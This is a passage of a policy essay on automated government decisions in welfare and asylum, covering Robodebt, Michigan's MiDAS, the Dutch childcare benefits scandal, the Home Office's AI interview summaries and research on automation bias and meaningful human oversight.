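Defenders of automation reply that a shared mistake is also easier to repair. Coglianese and Lai point out that correcting one algorithm may be simpler than retraining many officials. Once somebody finds that the model wrongly rates applicants with poor memories as less credible, the tribunal can change it and review every similar refusal. This is harder to do with judges who were swayed by their previous case. But the correction may come too late for people Britain has already returned.

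People can share mistakes too. Before *HJ (Iran)*, British tribunals applied the same wrong test to gay asylum seekers for years, even though a human judge decided each appeal. The recent rise in American refusals occurred among most of the long-serving judges that TRAC followed. Having many judges protects appellants from a shared error only if those judges think independently.

How soon somebody finds a repeated error therefore determines whether it does lasting damage. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, its test results and every version. If a change to the model effectively changed the rule it applied, a new legal process would be required. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited the system against set standards. One audit could cover many cases, so it would be cheaper than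 reviewing each decision separately.

That would catch a model that became harsher after an update, but it would help less with an error that the model had from the start and the auditors shared. A tribunal could improve its chances of finding such errors by sending a random sample of appeals to experienced judges who did not know the model's answer, and by investigating every kind of case in which they regularly disagreed with it. Those judges would need to keep hearing appeals of their own, because people who only check a model's work would eventually lose the experience that makes their disagreement useful.

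## What has happened when states automated welfare and asylum decisions?

An Australian program for recovering benefits made the same error in case after case. A member of a human tribunal identified the error within a year of the program's national launch, but the government let it continue for more than two years afterward. Michigan and the Netherlands also let people challenge decisions before human judges, but both still treated tens of thousands of people unjustly.

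### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran a scheme, popularly called "Robodebt", to recover overpaid benefits. A program compared the income a claimant had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the annual income her employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, Centrelink wrote to her and told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her old payslips, the program divided her annual income by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight of the year. It then recalculated her benefit and billed her for the difference.

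Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging earnings was reliable only for people with a steady income. Many claimants had worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

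| Invented figures, in A$ for each fortnight on benefit | Using her real income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 550 | 100 |
| Benefit paid | 550 | 550 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment adds up to A$5,850. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

The method was also unlawful, because an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned while on benefits. Government lawyers had warned of this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The government should have had to prove the debts, but the scheme made claimants disprove them, sometimes with payslips five or six years old.

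By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The scheme eventually cost taxpayers about A$2 billion and contributed to self-harm in some cases, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

A claimant could ask Centrelink for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. But Carney (2023) writes in *The Automated Welfare State* that Centrelink's debt calculations were full of acronyms and hard to follow, and that its internal reviewers often looked only for basic mistakes, such as a wrong record of whether someone had a partner. The tribunal corrected 0.05% of the errors.

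Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on that tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He made four more such rulings that year. The government did not renew his appointment when it ended in September.

Each ruling settled only the appellant's own debt, so the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and other claimants and their advisers seldom heard about them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where a defeat would have been public. Instead it accepted its losses and kept averaging other claimants' income. Carney endorses the view that the government "gamed" the appeal system.

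Langford describes how advocacy groups also put pressure on the government by building a website that automated complaints and helped people to organise. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging had not been enough to prove her debt. It then stopped relying on the method and later refunded the money. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action in 2021, and the judge who approved the settlement called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

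### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When these differed, it posted multiple-choice questions to the claimant's online account asking, for example, why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. She had ten days to answer. If she didn't reply, or chose certain answers, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at her case.

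Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records doesn't prove. An employer may have mistyped something or may honestly disagree with the claimant about whether she resigned. MiDAS also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which could create false overlaps between work and benefits, as Robodebt did. A claimant's failure to respond proved even less than a mismatch, because many people had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts.

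The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. That is about 44,000 false findings in total. Staff involvement did not make a finding reliable, but the figures don't measure how much it helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

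Michigan demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly taking $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. Some claimants reported fines as high as $100,000, according to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024).

A claimant had 30 days to appeal and could then argue her case before an administrative law judge. The agency had to prove that she had meant to deceive it, which was difficult with only a mismatch as evidence. But many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages, long after the deadline. Calo and Citron add that automated American benefit systems often kept no record of why they had reached a result, and that automation bias limited the value of judicial review.

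Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and later that year the agency stopped making fraud findings by machine alone. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

Michigan also changed its law so that the agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide whether the person broke the law on purpose. Unlike a rule about appeals, this requirement protects people who never open the notice. The 44% error rate is a reason to check whether employees actually examine the facts.

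### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and later checks whether parents were entitled to them. Between 2013 and 2019, it used a statistical model trained on earlier applications to score new ones by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, which made it harder for them to see that the score might be unfair.

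But the model only selected files for inspection, and officials calculated the debts. Officials also started some of the most notorious investigations themselves. They suspected a childminding agency of fraud and then stopped the benefits of parents who used it.

The debts were so large because officials read the law harshly. If a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, or couldn't prove that she had, officials treated her as entitled to nothing for the whole year. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all €12,000. Officials also classed many parents as grossly negligent or dishonest and refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

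The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

Many parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and lower courts generally followed it. In October 2019 the Council reversed its position and allowed the authority to reduce a demand to an amount proportionate to what a parent had failed to pay. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the Council could have read it that way earlier. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised the courts as well as ministers and officials, and judges have since acknowledged that they failed to protect the parents.

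The scandal came to light largely through the work of journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

The Dutch case is the most awkward of the three for anyone who relies on human appeals. In Australia, a tribunal member found the error, but the government ignored his reasoning. The Dutch parents reached human judges who could have helped them, but the judges enforced the rule that was ruining them. A better risk model would only have changed who faced that rule.

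### A formula that the tribunal must apply

Australia is preparing to calculate disability budgets by formula, and a tribunal may have little power to depart from the result. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and costs over A$50 billion a year. At present, plans are based on the individual supports each person needs.

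Adults will move to a new system between April 2027 and the end of 2030, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*. A trained assessor will interview each participant about their needs, and a "budget method" will use the assessment to calculate a total budget. The government dropped a similar plan in 2021 after critics called it "robo-planning". That plan would have given each person one of 400 template budgets, according to Carney.

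Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* recounts a December 2025 Guardian report on an internal staff briefing. The briefing suggested that computers would generate NDIS plans and that staff could not amend them. The same month, the agency that runs the scheme announced that trained staff would always approve plans. Both could be true, because staff could be required to approve plans without having the power to change them.

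The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) sets out what appeals will cover. Someone who is unhappy with her budget can still ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals. But the tribunal will no longer look at individual supports. It will mainly check whether the assessment captured her needs accurately and whether the official applied the budget method correctly. It can arrange a new assessment, which may raise her budget, lower it or leave it unchanged.

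The department and disability organisations disagree about how much this takes away. The department says the tribunal's legal role has not changed, since it has the same powers as the official and follows the same rules. In a joint statement, Disability Representative Organisations object that the tribunal "cannot vary a participant's plan".

Even on the department's account, the tribunal's power looks narrow. Suppose the method gives a woman A$60,000, but she can prove the help she needs costs A$75,000 because the nearest therapist is three hours away. The tribunal can order a new assessment if the assessor overlooked the distance. But if the assessor recorded it and the method allows too little for travel, the official has applied the rules correctly and there is no error for the tribunal to correct.

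The rules may still change. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Table of new framework planning rules* (2026) scheduled the rule on the budget method for August to October 2026. On 1 October, *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), by the national disability organisation PWDA, said the details of budget-setting were still being developed.

In the Robodebt appeals, Carney could rule against averaging because no law allowed it. If Parliament had written averaging into the Social Security Act, he would have had to apply it, however poorly it matched the claimant's earnings during the year. Putting the budget method into legal rules removes the risk of another unlawful scheme, but it also removes the argument that won those appeals. People could still challenge the rules themselves in court, though that is much harder.

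A separate change allows computers to make some NDIS decisions without an official. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026 as part of a larger package, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to NDIS (2026). PWDA gives 27 August as the start date for the automation powers.

The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the bill, as it stood in July, would let computer programs make even decisions that normally involve judgment, but only after the agency's chief executive has reduced that judgment to a published decision tree. For example, a program could approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case that the tree doesn't cover goes to a person. The agency must tell people when a computer made the decision, the chief executive can replace a wrong result, and existing rights of appeal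 continue.

Robodebt lacked several of these safeguards. But the requirement that programs use only objective criteria would not have stopped it, because dividing an annual income by 26 is objective. The more relevant protection is the chief executive's duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a person could lawfully have made the same decision. That protection depends on someone with enough power at the agency listening when its lawyers object, which did not happen in 2014.

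Critics wanted more. In May, the Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at UTS, warned of "hidden limitations on internal and external review" in the bill. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed a single law for automated decisions across the federal government, covering aged care and unemployment payments as well as disability. It would let humans override a computer's decision. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support her bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

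### Does any state refuse asylum by machine?

Most of the automated systems that researchers and governments have described in asylum and immigration identify people, assess risks or approve simple applications. In the working draft *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) sort the systems at EU borders into four types: identity checks, risk assessments, border surveillance, and experimental lie and emotion detectors. None of these decides asylum claims. Their example of a fully automatic decision is an airport gate that checks a passport and lets the traveller through. If the gate cannot match the traveller's face or fingerprints, a border official checks their identity.

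Visa systems also often automate all or part of an approval but leave refusals to people. Since 2018, Canada has used software to find straightforward visitor visa applications and automatically make part of the decision to approve them, but only an officer may refuse one. Under the law that created ETIAS, the EU's travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa, the system issues a permit automatically if its checks find nothing. If they find something, national officials must review the application, and only they can refuse it. Finland's automatic residence permits also go only to applicants who clearly qualify.

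Machines play a more direct part in decisions when they supply evidence. Germany's asylum office uses software that estimates an applicant's dialect from a voice recording, as a clue to where he comes from. In 2018 its reported error rate was about 15%. An official still decides the claim, but an applicant whose dialect the software misidentifies may struggle to persuade her that he is telling the truth. Britain's Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews, and a caseworker still makes the decision.

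An earlier British case shows how much harm a machine can do without formally deciding anything. In 2014 the Home Office asked ETS, an American testing company, to find people who had sent someone else to sit their English test for a visa. ETS used voice-recognition software followed by human listeners, and classed 97% of about 58,000 tests as invalid or questionable. The Home Office cancelled thousands of visas on this evidence, and many students had to leave the country before they could appeal. By 2019 people accused of cheating had won more than 3,000 appeals, although some won on human rights grounds unrelated to the test.

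None of these systems refuses asylum without a human decision. Some states may still do so, because governments publish little about how they process claims. There is no good record for judging machine refusals of asylum, so supporters and opponents must both argue from cases about benefits, visas and border checks.

### Student aid in Sweden

Benefit systems also use automation without causing a scandal. The closest comparison with Robodebt is Sweden's student aid programme, which also handles incomes that vary during the year. According to Carney, Swedish case officers explained the calculation to the student and let her correct errors immediately. In Australia, claimants received no adequate explanation of how Robodebt had treated their yearly income.

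This is evidence that Sweden handled mistakes better, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes its system made. It suggests that computers can check incomes without producing false debts on Robodebt's scale. The woman who worked for half the year could have ended her case with one phone call if somebody had told her that the program treated her as having worked all year.

Centrelink had used computers for decades before Robodebt. Carney credits its early systems with greatly improving efficiency and preventing some of the worst mistakes as the agency cut experienced staff.

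Langford warns against cherry-picking failures. His example is welfare software in Ontario that made 1,132 eligibility errors, involving payments worth US$101 million. Auditors reported the problem in 2015, but he had difficulty finding evidence of it in their later reports, so the province may have fixed it.

Officials make mistakes on a large scale too. Martin and colleagues cite government figures for food stamps, the main American programme that helps poor people buy food. In nearly half of the refusals in 2022, officials had either made the wrong decision or failed to give proper notice. The figure combines two kinds of failure, so it isn't directly comparable with MiDAS's 85%. But it means we can't assume that the people MiDAS replaced would have made few mistakes.

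### Would reserving appeals for people have helped?

In all three welfare scandals, the law already let people appeal to a human judge or tribunal. Requiring humans to decide appeals would therefore have changed little for the woman with the false debt of A$5,850, the Michigan worker who never saw the questions or the parent who was missing €300.

Human appeals still mattered, because Carney was free to rule against the department's method. A machine built by the department to follow department policy would have confirmed the debts. This is an argument for a human tribunal until someone shows that a machine would not follow its owner's unlawful instructions.

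Other changes would have helped far more people. The law could require a department that loses on a point affecting thousands of similar cases to either appeal or apply the ruling to all of them. That would have forced Australia's government to defend income averaging in public in 2017 or give it up. The law could also require a state to speak to someone before treating her silence as proof of debt or fraud.

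Martin and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of results, which would have exposed MiDAS's errors almost at once. With 85% of the findings wrong, the chance that ten random cases would all be right is less than one in 100 million (0.15¹⁰). The same check would have helped Dutch parents little, because officials who shared the all-or-nothing reading of the law would have marked the repayment demands as correct.

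The scandals are only indirect evidence about language models, because Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules and the Dutch model produced a risk score. A capable language model that read "I only worked until June" in a note might well work out that the average was misleading, but it might still calculate the average if the department told it to.

A language model could also make a bad scheme harder to challenge. Robodebt's letters were confusing enough to make people suspicious. A clear, polite letter that mentioned the claimant's job and explained the debt step by step might have made the same unlawful debt look convincing, and even fewer people might have appealed.

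## If a machine drafts and a human signs, who has decided?

Britain's Home Office says that trained people decide every asylum claim. But since April 2026 its caseworkers have been able to use machine-written summaries of asylum interviews, and a caseworker who relies on one may refuse a claim because the summary left something out. Her signature settles who is legally responsible, but whether she made the decision depends on what she read, how long she had to think about it, and whether she could have reached a different result.

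The same is true of a judge who signs a machine's draft. A rule that reserves appeals for people therefore needs to specify what the person must do.

### From interview to decision letter

A caseworker interviews the asylum seeker, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A language model writes a short summary of it, which the caseworker deciding the claim reads to familiarise herself with the case. She can also type questions about conditions in the asylum seeker's country into a second tool, which searches the department's country policy notes and summarises what it finds. She is supposed to open the full notes too, and read all the evidence before she decides. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, identify the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They point out that both tools write new text rather than only retrieving existing text, so either can omit an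 important fact.

The department tested the tools between May and December 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the summary tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than colleagues without it, which implies about 49 minutes rather than 72. The policy search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. The department treats these figures only as indications, because caseworkers logged their own times and offices were chosen by availability.

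Specialists read every summary before caseworkers in the trial could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that those made with the tool were about as good as those made without it. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the tool had influenced their decisions. Both results are less reassuring than they sound, because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

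Since the national rollout, caseworkers have had no such filter. Home Office specialists checked just 203 summaries between April and July 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, puts this at 0.3% of the total. The total is an estimate because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 failed the first check, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second check failed that too, or 15% of the whole sample.

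Those rates look worse than the 9% in the trial, but the tests may have differed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that a summary now fails if specialists find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low score on that. The published failure rate may therefore understate how often summaries omit important facts, which is the mistake a caseworker is least likely to notice.

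Ministers reply that the tools only assist. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, the Home Office minister Alex Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to check a summary against the transcript. Norris also said specialists were still testing the policy search, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

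Illingworth sees a contradiction in the government's position. The 23 minutes are saved on reading the transcript, so he asks, in effect, how caseworkers can save that time if they really read all of it. The explanation may be innocent, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. But reading faster in this way can also lead them to miss what the outline leaves out.

The asylum seeker could often spot the gap at once. He may correct the record of his interview, but he never sees the summary. In another answer, the Home Office confirmed that it gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. Responding to a separate report by Open Rights Group, the department said that trained specialists make the decisions and that it plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

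Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. The average number of initial decisions a month has fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Staff shortages or policy changes could explain both, so the figures don't show that the tools cause delays. But decisions have not yet become quicker, despite the 23 minutes saved on a transcript.

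Caseworkers have strong reasons to take shortcuts. The independent borders inspector surveyed them in mid-2025, before most of them had the summary tool (Tuckett 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). Of the 252 who answered, 84% thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2% thought they put quality first. More than three-quarters said two hours was too short for a thorough interview. In the year to May 2025, 42% of caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job.

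Inspectors found that some staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT, which the department had not approved for the purpose, in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with it. A ban alone would therefore not stop machine drafting in an office where people are short of time.

Tuckett's figures also show how poor the unassisted work was. Only 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 met the department's own standard, and reviewers thought 6% were probably wrong or had failed on something such as safeguarding. A good summary might help a new recruit who would otherwise struggle to follow a long interview, so the objection must be to summaries that nobody checks.

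### How a true summary can mislead

Suppose that on page 9 of the transcript, the man who fled torture tells his interviewer that the police arrested him in March and held him for two days. On page 31, when she asks about a scar, he says they arrested him again in June, held him for three weeks and burned his arm. His written statement describes only the June arrest, because that was when they tortured him.

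The machine produces this summary: "Police arrested him in March and held him for two days. He has a scar from a burn that officers inflicted in custody." Both sentences are true, but they refer to different arrests. A caseworker who compares the summary with his statement will think he has changed the month of his arrest and lengthened his detention from two days to three weeks. She refuses the claim as inconsistent, although he has told the same story throughout.

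This summary would pass a check for factual errors. The caseworker could find the June arrest in the transcript, but the designers left page references out of the trial's summaries to keep the tool simple. She would have to search for something she doesn't know is there. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that omissions like this may affect outcomes unpredictably.

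A human colleague could have written the same summary. The risk is also smaller if the caseworker conducted the interview herself and remembers the scar. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of respondents said the interviewer often or always made the decision in their unit. The risk is greatest when the file passes to someone new, perhaps because the interviewer has resigned.

The law does not excuse the mistake, because officials must consider all the relevant evidence. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful and, as Electronic Immigration Network reports, warns of "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on the summaries will overlook something relevant. But a court can correct such an oversight only if somebody notices it. The refusal letter says the man's account is inconsistent and doesn't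 mention a summary. A good lawyer would point the tribunal to page 31, but without one he may just insist that he is telling the truth.

### Copilot in the tribunal

If the man appeals, the judge may use Copilot for anything short of analysis. Judges can use the tool's list of disputed issues to fill in a decision template, according to Eastern Eye. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said in a training video that it can also summarise the background, the witness statements and the arguments, so that judges arrive better prepared. Judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver the decision.

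It is hard to keep analysis out of a list of issues. For the man with two arrests, a machine working from the refusal letter might write, "Was the appellant detained for two days or for three weeks?" The question looks neutral, but it assumes he was detained only once. If it becomes a heading in the template, the judge will have to choose between two true answers.

The judge can avoid this more easily than the caseworker can. She will usually hear the appellant in person, and either side can tell her that the question is wrong. The courts service says the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate. Dictation doesn't harm the judge's independence, because she has to know what she thinks before she starts speaking. But a template with its headings already filled in reaches her before she has made up her mind, and the appellant should at least see the headings while he can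 still object to them.

### Nevada's five-minute decisions

Nevada planned to go further and have a machine recommend the result. In 2024 the state agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system to help with unemployment appeals, Todd Feathers reported in Gizmodo that September (*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*). A referee, the official who decides these appeals, would still hold the hearing. The system would then analyse the transcript and write a recommendation on whether the claimant should get benefits, which the referee would review before any decision went out.

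State officials promised that a person would review every decision before it was issued. They also hoped to cut the writing time from several hours to about five minutes in some cases. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save that much time only if the review was very cursory.

She has a point, although referees don't spend all of those hours deciding. A referee who has just heard the witnesses may know at once who should win and then spend the afternoon writing up the facts. A machine could do that writing and leave the judgment to the referee. In five minutes, the referee can read a short draft and see whether it matches what she already thinks, but checking it against an hour's testimony would take longer.

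A Nevada court reviewing the case generally cannot replace the referee's findings with its own view of the facts. If the machine invents a resignation that nobody mentioned at the hearing and the referee misses it, the claimant may be unable to get the error corrected in court.

Nevada's plan attracted a lot of attention, but published results are hard to find, including figures for how often referees reject a recommendation. The plan is therefore better evidence of what governments hope to save than of what referees do when a draft is wrong.

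### How readily do officials defer?

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that alerted them to events but occasionally missed one. When it did, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, though their instruments showed everything they needed. Students without the computer responded correctly 97% of the time. The danger with a summary is that people who expect a machine to point things out stop looking for themselves.

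Studies of public officials have had more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made simulated decisions about teachers' jobs. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in all three experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants.

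The second experiment did find that participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, wherever the advice came from. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary of stereotyping.

These results count against the idea that officials defer to computers more than to human experts. But the experiments only compared the two, so they don't show how far officials defer to advice of any kind. A caseworker who trusts a machine's summary no more than a colleague's would still miss the June arrest.

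*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock system that recommended what to do. Officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations of the machine's reasoning made no difference. A reviewer like that will resist a bad recommendation that surprises her, but is much less likely to reject one that confirms a prejudice, such as a summary that seems to show an asylum seeker lying.

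The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, where the child welfare office uses an algorithm to score families for risk. A technical fault caused it to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff who screen reports were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that staff in the same office reduced the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

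In Poland's job centres, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get, and clerks could change the result. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz report in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Perhaps they deferred to the program or had no time to question its results. A few may have adjusted the answers they typed in to get the result they wanted. We can't tell from the figure alone which explanation is right, or how many people were put in the wrong group.

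Much of the difference probably lies in what else officials knew. The Allegheny staff knew details of the report that the score did not reflect, so they had grounds to question the score. A caseworker who reads a summary instead of the transcript has nothing to check it against. That favours scores and recommendations over summaries, although governments usually rank them the other way round. An official who knows the file can disagree with a recommendation, even though it looks more dangerous because it names a result.

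### What is the human there to do?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies that call for it. Some forbid decisions by machine alone, some require that officials be able to override the machine, and some require that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green argues from research on automation bias that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He thinks the policies therefore make things worse, because they let governments justify doubtful systems with a safeguard that doesn't work, and they shift the blame for mistakes from the agency and its supplier to the official who signed.

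Before an agency used an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its officials can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification and evidence and reject the proposal. Under this rule, the Home Office would have had to plant faulty summaries in its trial to see whether caseworkers noticed them. Instead, specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them.

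The Allegheny studies suggest that Green is a little too pessimistic about what people can do, but they also support his remedy by showing that oversight can be measured. A harder problem is that his evidence can support opposite conclusions. If people cannot supervise machines, a government could remove either the machine or the person, and Lobel recommends removing the person where the machine performs better. Green's argument rules out only the comfortable middle position of keeping both and assuming that each makes up for the other's faults.

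*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes nine roles for a human working alongside a machine. The human may be there to correct errors, keep things running when the machine fails, justify the result, protect the dignity of the person affected, or take the blame. Other roles are to slow the process down, help people deal with the system, or stand in for human values. The ninth is the "warm body", whose presence mainly preserves a human job.

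They warn that lawmakers often demand a human without choosing among these, and assume that adding one will combine the strengths of people and machines, when it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. An official with five minutes per file is slower than the machine but too rushed to exercise any judgment. The three professors want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and to give the person the training and conditions the role requires.

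Their list is useful for welfare and asylum appeals because there are different reasons for wanting a person involved. A judge who is there to correct errors can review a random sample of cases, or only those that look odd. If she is there because somebody should answer for disbelieving an appellant, she has to consider every refusal herself. Taking the blame is the easiest role to fill, but an appellant wrongly accused of changing his story gains little if the only result is that the caseworker loses her job.

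Vos gives the example of a judge handed 1,000 machine recommendations. At ten minutes each, she would need more than four working weeks. At one minute each, she could finish in a little over two days, but she would have signed 1,000 decisions without reading the files. Under the law in several countries, it would matter whether such decisions were really automated. The judge herself could probably tell if someone asked her why a particular appellant lost.

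### When the machine checks the human's draft

At the US Social Security Administration, judges decide disability appeals, and they or their staff write the decisions. A program called Insight then reads the draft and flags possible mistakes, which reverses the usual order of a machine drafting and a human signing. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2022), by Glaze, Ho and colleagues, describes the program. Kurt Glaze, who developed Insight, had worked on these cases as a lawyer at the agency.

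The Insight program checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, a draft may contain a finding that a woman cannot stand for more than two hours a day, but also a refusal of benefits because she could do a job that involves standing all day. Or it may include a job code that doesn't exist. The program flags the passage, and a person decides whether anything is wrong.

The machine's mistakes do much less harm in this order. A false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time, and a missed contradiction leaves the draft no worse than it would have been without the program, as long as people keep checking as carefully as before. The students in the flight simulator did not, and writers may not either, so the agency would need to make sure they don't come to treat a clean report as approval.

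The tool can find contradictions within a decision, but a judge who wrongly disbelieves a claimant may write a consistent refusal. To detect that the judge had overlooked page 31, the machine would need to compare the draft with the whole file. Copilot's check for omissions in British tribunals comes close to this. If it compares the decision with the full evidence, it could catch the omission of the June arrest. But if it compares the decision with a summary that left the arrest out, it will report that nothing is missing.

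### Conditions for a real human decision

The person who signs a decision has made it if a different file could have led her to a different result. The judge with 1,000 recommendations fails that test, because she would have signed the same thing whatever the files contained. To pass it, a judge or official must be able to learn what is in the file, think about it and act on her conclusion.

She therefore needs to have the full record and use it. Any summary should give a page reference for each statement so that she can check it in seconds. References do not show what is missing, and the appellant is the best person to find that. A tribunal could send him the summary a week before the hearing and ask what it leaves out. This would cost very little, and the man with two arrests would have spotted the mistake immediately. An appellant may need an interpreter or an adviser to read the summary,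 so the judge cannot treat his silence as agreement.

The person who signs also needs enough time, and managers have to base that time on the length of the file rather than the speed of the machine. On the Home Office's figures, reading a transcript properly took about 72 minutes before caseworkers had the tool. If managers respond to a 23-minute saving by raising the daily target, caseworkers will no longer have time to read the full transcript when a case looks odd.

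The official who signs must have the authority to overrule the machine in practice as well as in the rules. The Australian assessors who could not override the aged care tool had no such authority. An official has little more if disagreeing means filling in a form, persuading a supervisor and missing her target, while agreeing takes one click. A tribunal could even out the effort by requiring her to write reasons in her own words whichever way she decides. For judges, real authority also requires that their jobs not depend on how often they disagree with the machine.

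Of these conditions, forming a view before seeing the machine's has the most direct experimental support. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge a series of defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging for themselves. The participants were not judges, who may be harder to sway. But the precaution is simple. After reading the file and hearing the appellant, the judge writes down the result she favours and her main reason, and only then opens the draft. If the draft changes her mind, her note provides a record of the change, and she should explain it in the decision.

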